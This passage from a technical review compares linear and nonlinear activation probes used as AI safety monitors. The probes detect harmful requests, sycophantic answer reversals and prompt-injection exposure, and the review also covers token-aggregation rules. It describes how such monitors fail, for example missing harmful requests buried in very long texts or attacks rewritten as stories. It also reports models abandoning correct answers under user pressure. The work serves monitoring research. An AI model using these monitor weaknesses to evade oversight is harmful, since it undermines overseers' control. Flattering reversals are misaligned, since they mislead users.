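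Oldfield and colleagues also trained the probes on BeaverTails, where the polynomial probe again matched or beat the MLP probes. BeaverTails is less suitable for this purpose because its labels record whether a question and its answer are safe together. A dangerous question with a safe answer therefore counts as safe, but a probe applied only to the question has no information about the answer.

A better argument for the polynomial comes from testing the WildGuardMix probes on other datasets without retraining. ToxicChat contains 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them labelled toxic, and the OpenAI moderation set contains 1,680 texts, about 31% of them labelled harmful. All figures are percentages, for Gemma at layer 40 with a threshold of 0.5:

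| Probe | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat recall | ToxicChat false positives | OpenAI F1 | OpenAI recall | OpenAI false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.27 | 78.69 | 12.53 | 66.27 | 85.44 | 32.64 |
| Early-exit MLP | 52.97 | 82.79 | 10.07 | 67.39 | 89.66 | 34.46 |
| Polynomial | 57.66 | 82.24 | 7.99 | 69.02 | 90.04 | 31.95 |

On both datasets, the polynomial probe caught more harmful texts than the linear probe and flagged fewer harmless ones. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not make it match the polynomial probe on both measures, because raising it would lower recall further and lowering it would add false positives. A third dataset, HarmBench, has 200 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The linear probe caught 198 of these prompts, and the polynomial probe caught all 200.

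Some of the false positives reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers harmless, but both nonlinear probes flagged it, and Oldfield and colleagues consider the flag reasonable. The test also covers only one layer of one model, and again it is the layer where the linear probe is weaker, so a linear probe at layer 32 would be a fairer comparison.

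### Using the extra terms only for uncertain prompts

The polynomial can also run as a cascade, in which the linear part scores every prompt first. If the probability of harm is close to 0 or 1, the classifier stops. Otherwise it adds the quadratic terms and checks again, continuing one degree at a time up to degree 5. With cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the classifier stops after the linear part if the probability is 0.95 but continues if it is 0.6.

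With suitable cut-offs, the cascade often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. On Gemma, each degree above the first adds 344,128 weights. If 2% of prompts went through all five degrees and the rest stopped at the linear probe, the average prompt would use about 33,000 weights instead of 1.38 million.

This saving matters little when the probe reads an averaged activation, because the probe then runs only once per prompt, while Gemma uses about 27 billion weights for every token. The cascade is more useful for showing where the gain comes from. It cannot correct the linear part when that part confidently misclassifies a prompt, so if the cascade matches the full polynomial, the higher-order terms must help mainly with prompts near the linear boundary.

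### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compared the classifiers using much less training data and a harder test. The training set had 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which differ in topic as well as in harmfulness. The main test set had 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

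Schwarz trained logistic regression, an RBF kernel probe and an MLP probe on the same activations, taking the largest value of each entry over all tokens. On a broad test set that resembled the training data, all three scored at least 0.998 AUROC on every model. On the 70 pairs they did much worse. The table also includes a difference-of-means probe:

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | RBF kernel | MLP |
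|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.799 | 0.726 | 0.778 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.751 | 0.834 | 0.783 | 0.801 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.812 | 0.893 | 0.740 | 0.876 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.803 | 0.830 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.764 | 0.836 |

Logistic regression has the highest AUROC on all five models. It beats the MLP probe by 0.03 on average and the RBF probe by 0.09. If the difference of means had been the only linear baseline, the MLP probe would have seemed better than linear probes on four of the five models.

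Oldfield and colleagues trained on about 69,000 prompts, so the small training set may explain why the nonlinear probes did worse here. When Schwarz trained on the pairs and tested on held-out pairs, logistic regression, RBF and MLP probes all scored between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models. On Llama the scores were 0.994, 0.991 and 0.994. Part of this improvement may instead come from reading the last token of the request and, in most cases, a different layer. The pairs also contain verbal clues, since a classifier using only word counts reached 0.955 when trained on them. Even so, a linear boundary was enough once the training labels marked the right distinction.

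Linear probes also did better on a related task, detecting whether an AI agent has read text containing planted instructions. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the linear probe's lowest AUROC across four layers was 0.948, and the MLP probe's highest was 0.947. Both probes used the same learning rate and ten passes over the data, which may have left the MLP probe undertrained.

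### Several kinds of harm and one curved boundary

Fraud, weapons and harassment have little in common besides being harmful, so a model might represent them along separate directions. A nonlinear probe could then outperform a linear one, even if each kind of harm is linearly decodable.

Suppose the first entry of an activation measures how strongly a prompt concerns fraud, and the second how strongly it concerns weapons. A request for help with fraud is at (2, 0) and a request for a weapon at (0, 2). A recipe request is at (0, 0), and a harmless question about a crime novel, which touches on both subjects, is at (1.2, 1.2). No straight line separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because the midpoint of the two harmful points, (1, 1), lies between the two harmless points. Two linear probes together can separate them. One flags a prompt when the first entry is above 1.5, the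 other flags it when the second entry is above 1.5, and the prompt counts as harmful if either probe flags it.

Taking the higher of two linear scores is nonlinear, and the combined boundary has a corner. With more probes, the boundary can look like a curve. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with 16 probes and counts a token as harmful if any probe fires. An MLP probe or a polynomial could learn a similar boundary without category labels.

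Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, measured how much such directions differ. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten prompts per category and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. They then applied a singular value decomposition to the 55 weight vectors, which finds the directions that account for most of the vectors' combined squared length. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of this total.

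If the 55 probes all point in almost the same direction, taking their maximum gives nearly the same boundary as one linear probe. That would explain why nonlinear probes gain so little overall. The remaining 5% could still matter for a few unusual categories, which would fit the uneven gains Oldfield and colleagues found.

The similarity may come partly from the design, though. Every probe learned to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, so all 55 could have picked up the same general difference in style or subject. The test data for each category is also equivalent to only two prompts, a tenth of the 20 used per probe. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes by taking the maximum and tested them on school maths problems and harmful requests from HarmBench, accuracy averaged only 0.65 across layers.

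Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new linear probe on the remainder. The new probes were still accurate, which is evidence of a second useful direction. They suggest that each category may have a nonlinear representation, but this result isn't evidence of a curved boundary because the new probes were also linear. A more direct test would be to train one linear probe for each WildGuardMix category, take the highest score, and compare the result with the polynomial probe.

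### A large MLP detector without a linear baseline

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer MLP probe with 12.6 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activation at the last token. It reached F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues left out WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, so that score covers only the plain ones.

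They did not train a linear probe, so their results cannot show whether the MLP probe's hidden layers helped. They still conclude that the model organises safety information in a linearly separable form, but the success of an MLP probe cannot establish this.

Khatri and colleagues compare their detector with guard models, separate language models trained to screen text. A linear probe can also do well against guard models. On WildGuardMix, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe on layer 40 of Gemma scored 86.86. Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 76.85, and gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier, scored 86.63. Only the probe was trained on WildGuardMix, which gave it an advantage.

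### When one F1 point matters

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Suppose also that two probes score 87 and 88 on a balanced test set, that each probe's precision equals its recall, and that both make errors at the same rates in use as on the test set.

| | Probe with F1 of 87 | Probe with F1 of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 870 | 880 |
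| Harmful requests missed | 130 | 120 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 129,870 | 119,880 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 0.67% | 0.73% |

An improvement of one F1 point corresponds to catching ten more harmful requests and raising about 10,000 fewer false alarms. If every flagged request goes to a slower and more expensive check, the better probe reduces the number of these checks by almost 8%. Neither probe is usable at this threshold for a service that blocks flagged requests outright, since both would turn away about one harmless user in eight. Real traffic probably contains fewer adversarial prompts than WildGuardMix, so false-positive rates in practice should be lower.

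A service that blocks requests would choose a much stricter threshold. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A useful comparison for such a service would use recall at that refusal rate, which the F1 scores above do not give. If the polynomial's recall were one percentage point higher at that rate, it would catch ten more of the 1,000 harmful requests. That gain may justify using the polynomial, which adds almost no computation, where a single missed request could do great damage.

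The difference between the probes could matter more on unfamiliar data. At the error rates from ToxicChat, the linear probe would flag about 125,000 harmless requests in the million, and the polynomial probe would flag about 80,000. The polynomial probe would also catch 35 more harmful requests.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous can affect the number of false alarms more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe does. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". The probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in a different collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were like these, they alone would cause 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms, about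 three to four times the total that a 0.1% refusal rate allows.

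## Linear and nonlinear probes for sycophancy

Probe studies of sycophancy most often examine cases where a model answers a question correctly, the user questions the answer, and the model switches to a wrong one. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-3-4B on questions from TruthfulQA and challenged each answer with a phrase such as "are you sure?". The model switched from right to wrong in 21% of cases, kept a correct answer in 31%, corrected a wrong answer in 11%, and was wrong both times in 36%. The paper defines the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that the model switched to wrong ones, about 40% here (21 out of 52).

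Only two studies from 2026, one of them *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), appear to compare linear and MLP probes for sycophancy directly. Neither reports numerical detection scores for both kinds of probe on the same task, so there is much less evidence than for truth, deception or harmful requests.

### Detecting a reversal

Genadi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to separate dialogues where the model gave in from those where it did not. On Gemma's residual stream, accuracy peaked at 99.6% at layer 15, so a nonlinear probe could improve on this by at most 0.4 percentage points.

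A probe could do well on this task just by recognising wording, since the labelled dialogues appear to include the second answer and reversals often come with an apology. This would fit the high accuracy that Genadi and colleagues found even in the early layers.

Linear probes also leave little room for improvement in other studies that read the activations after the reply. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used logistic regression to classify replies from Llama 3.1 8B as rejecting, neutral or sycophantic, with accuracy between 94.5% and 97.3% at every layer tested.

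Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained separate linear probes for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fact probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. The opinion probe scored 0.92 on opinions and 0.70 on facts. A single linear probe trained on both kinds scored 0.92 on each, so a linear boundary could detect both even though the separate probes transferred badly.

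Predicting a reversal before the model replies is much harder. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, after the user objected. They compared dialogues only within the same question, so that a probe could not succeed by separating easy questions from hard ones. A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.78.

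A nonlinear probe has far more room to improve here, but Aamir and Bin Adil did not train one. They also did not report results for logistic regression, which might close part of the gap. An MLP probe would have little training data, since only 17 to 84 questions per model produced both outcomes.

The probe could also mistakenly learn which objections tend to work, because each dialogue about a given question used a different kind, such as plain doubt or an appeal to an expert. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated the two outcomes better than a threshold based on shuffled labels, even though the model has processed almost nothing beyond the wording at that point.

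### Signals in single attention heads

Genadi and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each attention head. Linear probes reached high accuracy only on a small group of heads in the middle layers. Two-layer MLP probes found a strong signal in more heads. The researchers expected this because an MLP is more expressive. They show the accuracies as heat maps but don't give an average gain.

This is some evidence that certain heads carry information about sycophancy that a linear probe cannot read from each head alone. It matters less for a monitor, which can use the residual stream, where every head adds its output. A linear probe on the residual stream was already almost perfect on this data.

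In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma-2 models and on the features that a sparse autoencoder computes from activations. This comes close to a third comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, because the features are a nonlinear function of the activations, and a linear probe on them can draw a curved boundary in the original activation space. The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for familiar data. In one, the probe on activations is 100% accurate and the probe on features is 93% to 100% accurate. In the other, the figures are about 60% and 80%, respectively.

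### Steering with the probes' weights

Genadi and colleagues next used the probes to change the models' behaviour. They scaled a probe's weight vector to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activations of the chosen heads while the model wrote its answers. A negative multiple should make the model less sycophantic.

In the main experiment, steering along linear directions lowered the sycophancy rate from 40.7% to 34.4% on Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% on Llama-3.2-3B. Steering Gemma's residual stream left the rate at 41.2%, even though the probes there were accurate, so probe accuracy did not guarantee effective steering.

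They then compared linear and MLP directions on a different split of TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct:

| Steering direction | Gemma, first answer | Gemma, second answer | Llama, first answer | Llama, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.0 | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Linear probe | 51.2 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| MLP probe | 42.0 | 32.9 | 39.0 | 37.8 |

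Genadi and colleagues label these figures as sycophancy rates, where lower is better, but the label is almost certainly wrong. A sycophancy rate depends on both answers, so the first answer cannot have its own rate. They also write that the linear direction gave the stronger improvement on Gemma, which is true only if higher values are better.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, steering Gemma with the linear direction produced 16 more correct second answers than no steering, while the MLP direction produced five fewer. On Llama, the linear direction produced six more and the MLP direction three more, a difference too small to show which works better on that model.

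Accuracy on the second answer is also an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because the linear direction raised Gemma's accuracy on the first answer by 6.1 points, before the user had expressed any doubt. The drop in accuracy from first to second answer shrank from 9.1 points to 5.5. With the MLP direction, accuracy on both answers fell by about three points and the drop between them stayed at 9.1.

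The main experiment shows the same problem. Based on its percentages, linear steering appears to have reduced Gemma's reversals only from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, while the number of wrong answers that the model corrected rose from 19 to 29. The effect was more specific to sycophancy in Llama, whose reversals fell from 44 of 85 correct answers to 21 of 84.

### Why the MLP direction is not a fair test

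For the MLP direction, Genadi and colleagues used the weights of the probe's final layer (a₁, …, a_m in the earlier formula), one for each hidden unit. They gave the probe as many hidden units as the model's activations have entries, so that they could add this vector to an activation. But each weight belongs to a hidden unit, which has no particular connection to the activation entry that the weight is added to.

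Suppose an activation has two entries and the probe computes

s = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

where a high score means sycophancy. If the first hidden unit reads x₁ and the second reads x₂, the final-layer weights are (1, −1). An activation at (2, 1) scores 1. Subtracting the weights moves it to (1, 2), which scores −1, as intended.

Swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the score the probe gives any activation, but it changes the final-layer weights to (−1, 1). Subtracting these weights moves the activation from (2, 1) to (3, 0) and raises the score to 3. The order of the hidden units depends on the random starting weights, so the same probe could provide a steering direction that works or one that does the opposite.

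The gradient would be a better choice. It is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the score fastest. For an MLP probe, it is the sum of a_j·u_j over the hidden units that are above zero, where u_j contains the unit's input weights. In the example, the gradient at the point (2, 1) is (1, −1), regardless of how the units are ordered. The gradient differs between activations, so a researcher would have to recalculate it at every token. Even then, changing the activation to lower the probe's score may not change what the model writes.

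The settings also favoured the linear probe, because Genadi and colleagues reused the number of heads and the steering strength they had tuned for linear directions in the main experiment. They suggest that some of the heads the MLP probes ranked highest only correlate with sycophancy. If so, the choice of heads could explain part of the difference.

This comparison also has no random direction as a control. In the main experiment, random directions in the attention heads raised Llama's accuracy on the second answer by 1.8 points, the same gain as the MLP direction produced here. The MLP result is therefore about what we might expect from an arbitrary vector, and is little evidence of how well a nonlinear probe could steer a model.

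Even linear directions fitted to the same replies can differ greatly in how strongly they steer a model. Bajwa and Poesio asked Llama-3.1-8B whether a candid reply was sycophantic while they steered its activations on the dialogue. At the highest strength, the direction from a linear probe with learned token weights shifted the model's judgement by 81% of the usual difference between candid and sycophantic replies. The direction from logistic regression on evenly averaged tokens never shifted it by more than 7% of that difference.

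The wording of the training replies also matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* compared three difference-of-means directions for giving in to a user. The most effective came from replies with an added short statement of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for the earlier answer.

### Predicting how strongly a model favours the user's answer

Duszenko found a much larger advantage for an MLP, but on a different task. Duszenko tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In each conversation, the user talks about a personal worry or experience, asks a multiple-choice science question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at plate boundaries. Duszenko kept only questions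 that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence in a model's reasoning that commits it to the user's answer. To find these sentences, Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. Linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% at distinguishing these anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. Duszenko did not train an MLP probe for this task, although the linear probes' accuracy left room for improvement.

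The comparison with an MLP concerns the strength of the model's preference at the end of each sentence, measured as

ln(P(correct answer) / P(user's answer))

The value is 1.10 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 20%, and −1.10 if those probabilities are swapped. Duszenko trained a linear regressor and an MLP regressor to predict this value from the activation. The results are in R², the share of the variation in the value that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

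| Model | Linear R² | MLP R² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.456 | 0.742 | 0.286 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.140 | 0.577 | 0.437 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.211 | 0.541 | 0.330 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.280 | 0.482 | 0.202 |

The average gain is 0.31. Duszenko repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, so an unlucky training run is unlikely to explain it.

A higher R² does not necessarily mean better detection, because R² depends on the exact values of the predictions, while AUROC depends only on their order. Suppose a linear probe's score z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true value is z³. The best straight-line prediction from z has an R² of 0.84, although z already ranks every example correctly. An MLP could raise R² to 1 without improving the ranking.

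Predicting the target may also require a nonlinear step even if the model stores its preferences linearly, because the letters of the correct answer and the user's answer vary between questions. Suppose one entry of the activation records how strongly the model prefers A to D, and another is 1 if A is correct and the user suggests D, and −1 in the opposite case. The value to predict is then the product of the two entries, which a linear regressor cannot compute, just as a linear probe could not detect correct replies in the earlier conversation example. A researcher could test this explanation by training linear regressors to predict the preference between each pair of letters, then using the known letters of the correct answer and the user's answer to select the right prediction.

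The train-test split could be another cause. Duszenko used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but does not say whether all sentences from one conversation were put in the same split. If they were not, a regressor could recognise a conversation from training and predict a value close to those of its other sentences. An MLP could do this more easily than a linear regressor.

The choice of layers may have hurt the linear regressor's performance. Duszenko considered only the last quarter of each model's layers, whereas Genadi and colleagues' probes did best in the middle layers. For harmful requests, Oldfield and colleagues found that much of the advantage of nonlinear probes over linear ones at late layers disappeared at earlier layers.

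Falcon has the largest gain, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Duszenko reports a balanced accuracy of 79.3% for the linear probe at layer 34, but elsewhere says that probes at the same layer fell to exactly 50%. In a separate test with a lower threshold for anchors, a classifier that used only the words of the reasoning reached 75.9% on Falcon, while the activation probe reached 67.2%.

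## How combining scores across tokens changes the result

Duszenko's sycophancy probes use one activation at the end of a sentence, while Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations of a whole prompt before scoring it. The rule for combining tokens can affect a probe's errors more than adding a hidden layer does, especially on long texts. Studies that introduce a more expressive probe often also change this rule, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

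### Rules for combining tokens

Let h₁, …, h_n be the activations of a text's n tokens, and let a linear probe give token j the score s_j = b + w·h_j. The table shows six ways to combine these scores into a single score for the text. The last two columns give each rule's results for a text in which one token near the middle scores 10 and all the others score −1. The moving average uses α = 0.5, and the window covers m = 10 tokens.

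| Rule | Score for the text | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_n | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_n) / n | −0.99 | −0.99999 |
| Maximum | the largest s_j | 10 | 10 |
| Softmax-weighted | (sum of e^(s_j)·s_j) / (sum of e^(s_j)) | 9.8 | −0.4 |
| Moving average | the largest E_j, where E₀ = 0 and E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rolling window | the largest average of m neighbouring scores | 0.1 | 0.1 |

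If the high-scoring token is the harmful part of the text, taking the mean almost removes its effect on the text's score. A harmless text in which every token scores −1 has a mean of −1, so the harmful text's mean is only 0.011 higher at 1,000 tokens and 0.000011 higher at a million. Ordinary differences between texts would hide a gap that small.

The softmax-weighted score behaves like the maximum on the shorter text because the highest-scoring token has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, far more than the combined weight of the other 999 tokens. In a text of a million tokens, the other tokens' combined weight is larger than that of the highest-scoring token. The score falls below zero at about 600,000 tokens.

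Taking the maximum token score avoids diluting a brief signal, but it causes more false alarms as texts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold by accident, independently of the others. The maximum would then flag about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and nearly all harmless texts with a million. Moving averages and rolling windows reduce this problem because they combine each token's score with those of nearby tokens, so a single accidental high score causes a false alarm only if it is high enough to outweigh the lower scores around it.

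An attention probe learns the weights separately from the scores:

S = (sum of e^(q·h_j)·(v·h_j)) / (sum of e^(q·h_j))

The vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines its score. A probe with several heads has a q and a v for each head and adds up the results. An attention probe is nonlinear overall even when it scores each token linearly, because the weights also depend on the activations.

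Attention can also dilute the signal. Suppose q·h_j is 10 higher for the harmful token than for the rest. That token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. With the same token scores as in the table, the text's score falls from 9.5 to −0.8. Keeping the weight at 96% among a million tokens would require a difference of about 17, and training on short texts does little to produce one that large.

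Covariance aggregation records which features occur together on the same tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use it to predict whether a model's forecast is correct. If H is the matrix with one activation per row, the rule computes

C = (1/n)·(HL)ᵀ(HR)

where L and R are learned matrices that project each activation down to k numbers. The score is a weighted sum of the k × k entries of C.

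Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a mean activation of (0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe with mean aggregation gives them the same score. Covariance aggregation can distinguish them because the average product of the two entries is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. Averaging this product is the same as giving each token a quadratic score and averaging the scores. A covariance probe, such as the one Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS, therefore changes both the aggregation and the shape of the boundary.

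Averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same result as averaging the per-token scores if the probe is linear, but usually not if it is nonlinear, such as an MLP. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1 on half the tokens and −1 on the other half. The absolute value of its average is 0, but the average of its absolute values is 1. Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations first, so their nonlinear probes could not use differences between tokens that cancel out in the average.

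### Short training texts and very long prompts

In a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Legitimate security work often resembles an attack. For example, a user might ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked or ask the model to check code for vulnerabilities.

Most of the probes were trained on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. Each probe's threshold was set using only short prompts. The probes were also tested on much longer texts, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The benign texts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

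The attention probes add an MLP with two layers of width 100, which processes each token's activation before the attention step. The ordinary attention probe applies attention across the whole text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests has ten heads, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest result.

The table gives error rates as percentages, using the random seed that did best on validation data for each type of probe.

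| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Benign long texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 1.05 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.01 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 0.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention, maximum at test time | 0.0 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 1.88 | 21.93 |
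| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 0.7 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 0.6 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 0.3 | 2.04 |

The miss rates differ by only about five percentage points on short attacks, but range from zero to almost 100% on long attacks. Most of the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks. In that case, the linear probe that averages across tokens would have missed 229 of them and the selected probe would have missed 7.

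The ordinary attention probe missed only 1.34% when trained on long texts, so its earlier failure was not due to a lack of capacity. That training took 22 times the resources because the activations of these texts do not fit in the accelerators' memory all at once. The selected probe achieved similar error rates on long texts without training on any.

The weighted error also covers multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and benign questions about security. Kramár and colleagues write that a missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on a benign security question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50. But the errors they report match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the linear probe's error would be about 12.3% with the mean and 8.5% with the moving average, so the moving average would have the lower error instead of the mean. The selected probe's error would be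 4.2%, still well below both.

Changing the aggregation did not solve every problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them, which was not much better than the linear probe with mean aggregation, which missed 47.56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%.

A probe can also pass uncertain prompts to a language model. One combination of the selected probe and Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

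### Separating aggregation from the hidden layers

Two comparisons in the Gemini study isolate the effect of aggregation. The first is between two linear probes that were both trained with the mean and differ only in how they combine token scores at test time. Switching from the mean to a moving average reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. In nearly all of these attacks, then, some short stretch of text had a high linear score that the mean had diluted.

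The moving average also caused many more false alarms. It flagged 13.55% of benign long texts and 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 0.5% and 8.20% for the linear probe with the mean. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks. Kramár and colleagues do not report AUROC for this test, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the threshold.

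The second comparison changes how an attention probe combines token scores after training, leaving its MLP unchanged. Each head keeps only the contribution of its highest-scoring token instead of averaging over tokens. The probe had missed most attacks with averaging. After the change, it caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97% of benign long texts, which is far too many false alarms.

The selected probe's low error on both kinds of long text is harder to explain. Unlike the linear moving-average probe, it has an MLP and learns attention weights. It also treats the ten tokens in each window equally before applying those weights, whereas a moving average with α = 0.5 gives three quarters of the weight to the latest two tokens. Any of these differences could account for its lower false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues define an MLP probe with mean aggregation, but their results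 tables include neither that probe nor a linear probe with the selected probe's windows.

Their appendix provides some indirect evidence from probes trained on public classification datasets with activations from Gemma-2-9B, where the training and test texts were similar. The median AUROC was 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.979 for both the rolling version and a version that uses the maximum. With the MLP included in all three, changing the aggregation made little difference on this data.

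Logistic regression from an earlier study had a median score of 0.951. The attention probe's MLP may explain much of the gap between the two probes, but their training procedures also differed. The gap was only about 0.01 on TruthfulQA and was largest on a dataset of everyday moral judgements, where logistic regression scored 0.83 and the attention probe 0.94. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP could explain why their attention probe also beat the 0.86 reported in earlier work.

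The appendix also reports that Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.815 on the same datasets, far below that of the earlier logistic regression. They attribute the low score to training settings designed for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. If they used similar settings in the cyber-misuse test, better training might have reduced the linear probes' errors there too.

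### Anthropic's production probes and segment-level scoring

Anthropic researchers proposed the moving-average rule in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, to help probes handle long texts. According to Kramár and colleagues, the paper also found that combining a probe with a language model could keep most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

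A monitor that runs while a model writes its reply needs a score that it can update after each token. Moving averages and windowed scores are easy to update this way. An attention probe's score can also be updated after each token by keeping running totals of the numerator and denominator in its formula.

Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combines several rules. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, describe its probe as a linear classifier that reads activations from many layers. It averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

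z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

During training, a softmax gives the highest-scoring windows the most weight. In use, a moving average smooths the window scores.

He and colleagues argue that this training objective still lets a few salient words dominate. An expert's harmless question about biology can contain the same terms as a request for help with a weapon. Their alternative averages the eight highest window scores instead of using softmax weights. They also add a penalty during training, but only for harmless exchanges:

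V = (sum of p_t·(z_t − μ)²) / (sum of p_t)

The weight p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t/2)) makes windows with higher scores count more, and μ is the average of the z_t weighted by p_t. The penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless text. It is not applied to harmful exchanges, because the evidence there may occur in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

Each token belongs to up to 16 overlapping windows, so one spike can raise all of the top eight, and averaging them does not guarantee eight independent pieces of evidence. In the earlier example, the 16 windows that contain the high-scoring token all average −0.31, so the average of the best eight is also −0.31, the same as the maximum over windows. The 16-token average within each window already dilutes the spike, and the penalty may provide some of the remaining benefit.

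On tests about biological threats, the new method raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. It also raised AUROC from one baseline's 0.974 to about 0.982, removing 31.2% of the remaining error. In the chemical domain, it beat the probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. Both probes score tokens linearly, so the gain required no hidden layer.

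The gains were smaller on general high-stakes conversations, at 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the new method trailed the best baseline by up to 1.4 points. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the chemical and biological data. He et al. suggest that the shorter texts and vaguer label definitions leave less sustained evidence to detect.

### Where the evidence sits in the text

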